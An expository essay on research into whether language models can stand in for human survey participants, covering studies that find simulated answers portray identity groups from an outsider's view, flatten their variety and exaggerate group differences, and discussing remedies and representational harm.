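Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared 3,200 people with four models run in 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna. They told the models to speak from the perspective of 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

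Everyone answered in their own words. One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Two were about political topics such as immigration, three were tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, and three tested how wide a range of answers the models could produce.

Wang and colleagues compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. For each of a model's answers, they found the closest answer from a member and the closest from an outsider, then compared the average distances. They also used five other measures, such as how many words the answers shared. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's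 answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

| Identity | Life in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, its response to a question about immigration mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that blindness affects someone's politics in this way.

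The models showed no such tendency when judging messages, where identity made little difference. Even on the other questions, members and outsiders often gave similar answers, so a model could be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members.

### Answers that vary too little

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied, using 100 answers from each model for each identity and question. They counted unusual words and phrases, calculated the average distance between pairs of answers and the total variance, and sorted the answers into five categories. On nearly every measure, the answers from all four models varied less than those from real members. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three of the five categories.

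The models often described non-binary people as struggling to get others to respect their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

The five categories are the weakest of these measures. People classified their own answers, while GPT-3.5 classified the models', so the categories may not have meant the same thing for both. The other three measures do not have this problem.

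### Why training on text might cause this

Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. Writers rarely state their own race or disability, so a model has little chance to connect what blind people write with the fact that they are blind. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often written by someone who is not blind. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people say about blind people.

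Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the way training rewards likely text. This cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that 70% of a group's members write in favour of a policy and 30% write against it. If a model gives a favourable answer probability q, its average error in training is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. It rises to 0.93 when q is 0.95, so training penalises a model that makes the group look nearly unanimous.

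Companies also train models to give answers that people approve of, which may make the models' answers less varied. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the GPT models. But Wizard Vicuna's answers still varied less than people's did, even though its developers had removed moralising answers from its training data. Another possibility is that the training text lacks variety because people who write about a group tend to repeat the same few things.

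### Three remedies

Wang and colleagues first replaced group labels with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man, because authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does. Using names usually brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black men and women, but it worked less well for white people.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, made GPT-4 write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

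The third remedy was for researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, such as ways a new product could cause harm. Describing imaginary people by their hobbies, pets and favourite meals usually produced a wider range than describing them by race or gender.

Researchers can also ask a model for the whole group's answers at once. Nicole Meister and her colleagues got more human-like variation by asking a model to simulate 30 people's answers or to state the likely distribution (Stanford University, 2025). The model's own probabilities for each answer were not very similar to the human distribution.

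### The same average with nobody badly hurt

Getting the average right would not solve the problem. Suppose a city wants to replace its staffed ticket offices with a phone app. It asks 100 blind residents to rate how the change would affect their lives, from −10 (worst) to +10 (best). Eighty like the app and answer +3. The other 20 also have hand tremors that prevent them from using a touchscreen. They could no longer travel alone, so they answer −7. The table compares the residents' answers with two simulations.

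| | Answers | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 80 at +3, 20 at −7 | +1 | 4 | −7 |
| First simulation | 100 at +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second simulation | 50 at +5, 50 at −3 | +1 | 4 | −3 |

An official who saw only the first simulation would think that the app slightly benefits every blind resident. The second simulation has the right average and standard deviation, but the change hurts nobody in it as badly as it would hurt the 20 residents. It also gives the official no reason to think of tremors or of keeping one office open.

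A similar error occurred in a real test. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared American adults' views on abortion with answers from Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic.

| Abortion should be | American adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
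| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

If we score these answers from 4 down to 1, the averages are almost the same, at 2.73 for the real adults and 2.76 for the simulated ones. But the standard deviation falls from 0.94 to 0.67, and one of the four views is missing from the simulated answers.

The simulation also undercounted people who were doing badly. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 20% of Americans have trouble falling asleep every day or most days, compared with 1% of the simulated adults. Someone who used such answers to compare two groups' health would overlook most of the people who sleep badly.

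### Labels or a long interview

A model might do better if given more information about each person than a few labels. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by interviewing 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The researchers gave each person's transcript to a model, which then answered the General Social Survey as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistently they repeated their own answers, since even a perfect simulation could not match them more closely than that.

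The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The ratio of the two figures is 0.85. For simulations that used only age, gender, race and political ideology, the ratio was 0.71.

In a revised version, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The model matched about 60% of people's answers when it had only labels, 69% when it had the interviews, and 73% when it had both the interviews and people's answers to other survey questions. The table compares the labels-only and interviews-plus-survey results with the participants.

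| | Labels only | Interviews and surveys | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's | About 60% | 73% | 80%, two weeks later |
| Standard deviation, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

More information about each person restored over half of the missing variation. It also made people's opinions less predictable from their politics, though still more predictable than in reality.

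A language model can predict individuals well and still misrepresent their group. In the same way, an image generator that always drew engineers as the more likely gender would draw only men. Park and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

In games where people divided real money, no simulation, including those using interviews, predicted individuals' choices better than guessing the average. The 2024 version reported that interviews reduced differences in accuracy between racial groups, but for Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 1.8 percentage points larger with interviews alone than with labels. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, the firm working with Gallup, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

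### Contrary results and newer models

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from individual data. The study used real people's answers to over 500 questions to build a simulation of each person, known as a digital twin. It then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. An accuracy of 1 means the twin always gives the same answer as the person, and 0 means its answer is always at the opposite end of the scale.

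| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic labels only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were no more accurate than simulations from labels, within the margin of error. They were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers, but the correlation was still weak, at about 0.2. Their answers also varied less than people's.

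These results may be consistent with Park's. Peng and colleagues tested many new topics, such as luxury shopping and hiring algorithms, on which a person's views might be hard to predict from their earlier answers. In Park's study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Individual data probably help most when they concern the subject of the question.

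Pew's test used a simulated twin for each real member of its survey panel. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that twins should preserve more variation, since two with similar profiles can still answer differently. But 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, while every answer was chosen by at least one real panel member. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated figures were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points. The average error was 12.5 points for white adults and 15.1 for Black adults, though part of this gap may be chance, because the real figures are less precise for smaller groups.

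The twins made some common opinions look almost universal. According to Pew, the twins put the share of Hispanic adults likely to follow the World Cup at 97%, when the real share was 43%. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

A simulation that understates the variety within groups can exaggerate these differences even if it gets every group's average right. Suppose two groups' averages are 0.5 standard deviations apart, so a random member of the higher group has a 64% chance of scoring above a random member of the other. If a simulation keeps the averages but reduces the spread within each group to 0.70 of its real size, the gap becomes 0.5/0.70, or 0.71 simulated standard deviations, and that chance rises to 69%.

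Some results are more favourable. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 50% for guessing. On opinion surveys, all three systems would have had to change only about 6% of their answers to match the real distributions, so they cannot have lost much variety there. However, Europeans in different groups often answer alike, which makes this result less impressive. On one set of questions, the paper's system would have had to change 4.5% of its answers, compared with 5.6% for someone who used the national figures for every group.

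Models can also predict averages well. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Predicting which of two messages will persuade more people does not require knowing how much their opinions vary.

Wang and colleagues expected newer models trained in the same way to keep both faults. Later evidence mostly supports their prediction about variety, but how much variety is lost depends on the model and the method. Park and colleagues found little loss when GPT-4o, an older model than Claude Opus 5.5, answered from labels. In Pew's comparison, GPT-5.1 made Americans' opinions look too extreme, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them look too moderate. *Position* (2025), which defends simulation as a research method, describes the remaining problems as solvable and recommends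 using simulations for pilot studies now.

### Measurement error or representational harm?

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish two risks of replacing people with models. A study may be invalid because the models' answers do not capture what the researcher wants to measure. It may also be unjust because it misrepresents some groups in their role as sources of knowledge.

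The loss of variety is a measurement error whenever someone uses a model's answers to estimate how a group's views or welfare vary. Asking more simulated members would not remove the error, just as asking more Finns would not remove the effect of a habit that all Finns share.

A language model answering as a member of a group can also cause representational harm by portraying a varied group as all alike. Wang and colleagues think this is especially serious for groups that others have long stereotyped or spoken for. They give the example of autistic people, many of whom want less stigma and more accommodation, while relatives and carers speaking for them may ask for medical treatment.

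The error and the harm do not always occur together. If a researcher tests a questionnaire on a model and deletes the answers unread, the answers may be wrong, but they have not lowered anyone's standing. The results for white people also suggest that the size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. The models answered like outsiders most consistently when describing life as a white person, but white Americans have many other chances to describe their own lives. A smaller error about blind people could do more damage if officials seldom hear from them directly.

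"Both" is therefore the best description when a simulation influences what people believe about a group. If the city relied on its first simulation, the 20 residents with tremors would also lose something more tangible, the ability to travel alone. A perfectly accurate simulation might have predicted their objection, but Wang and colleagues would still ask why the city had consulted a model instead of the residents.
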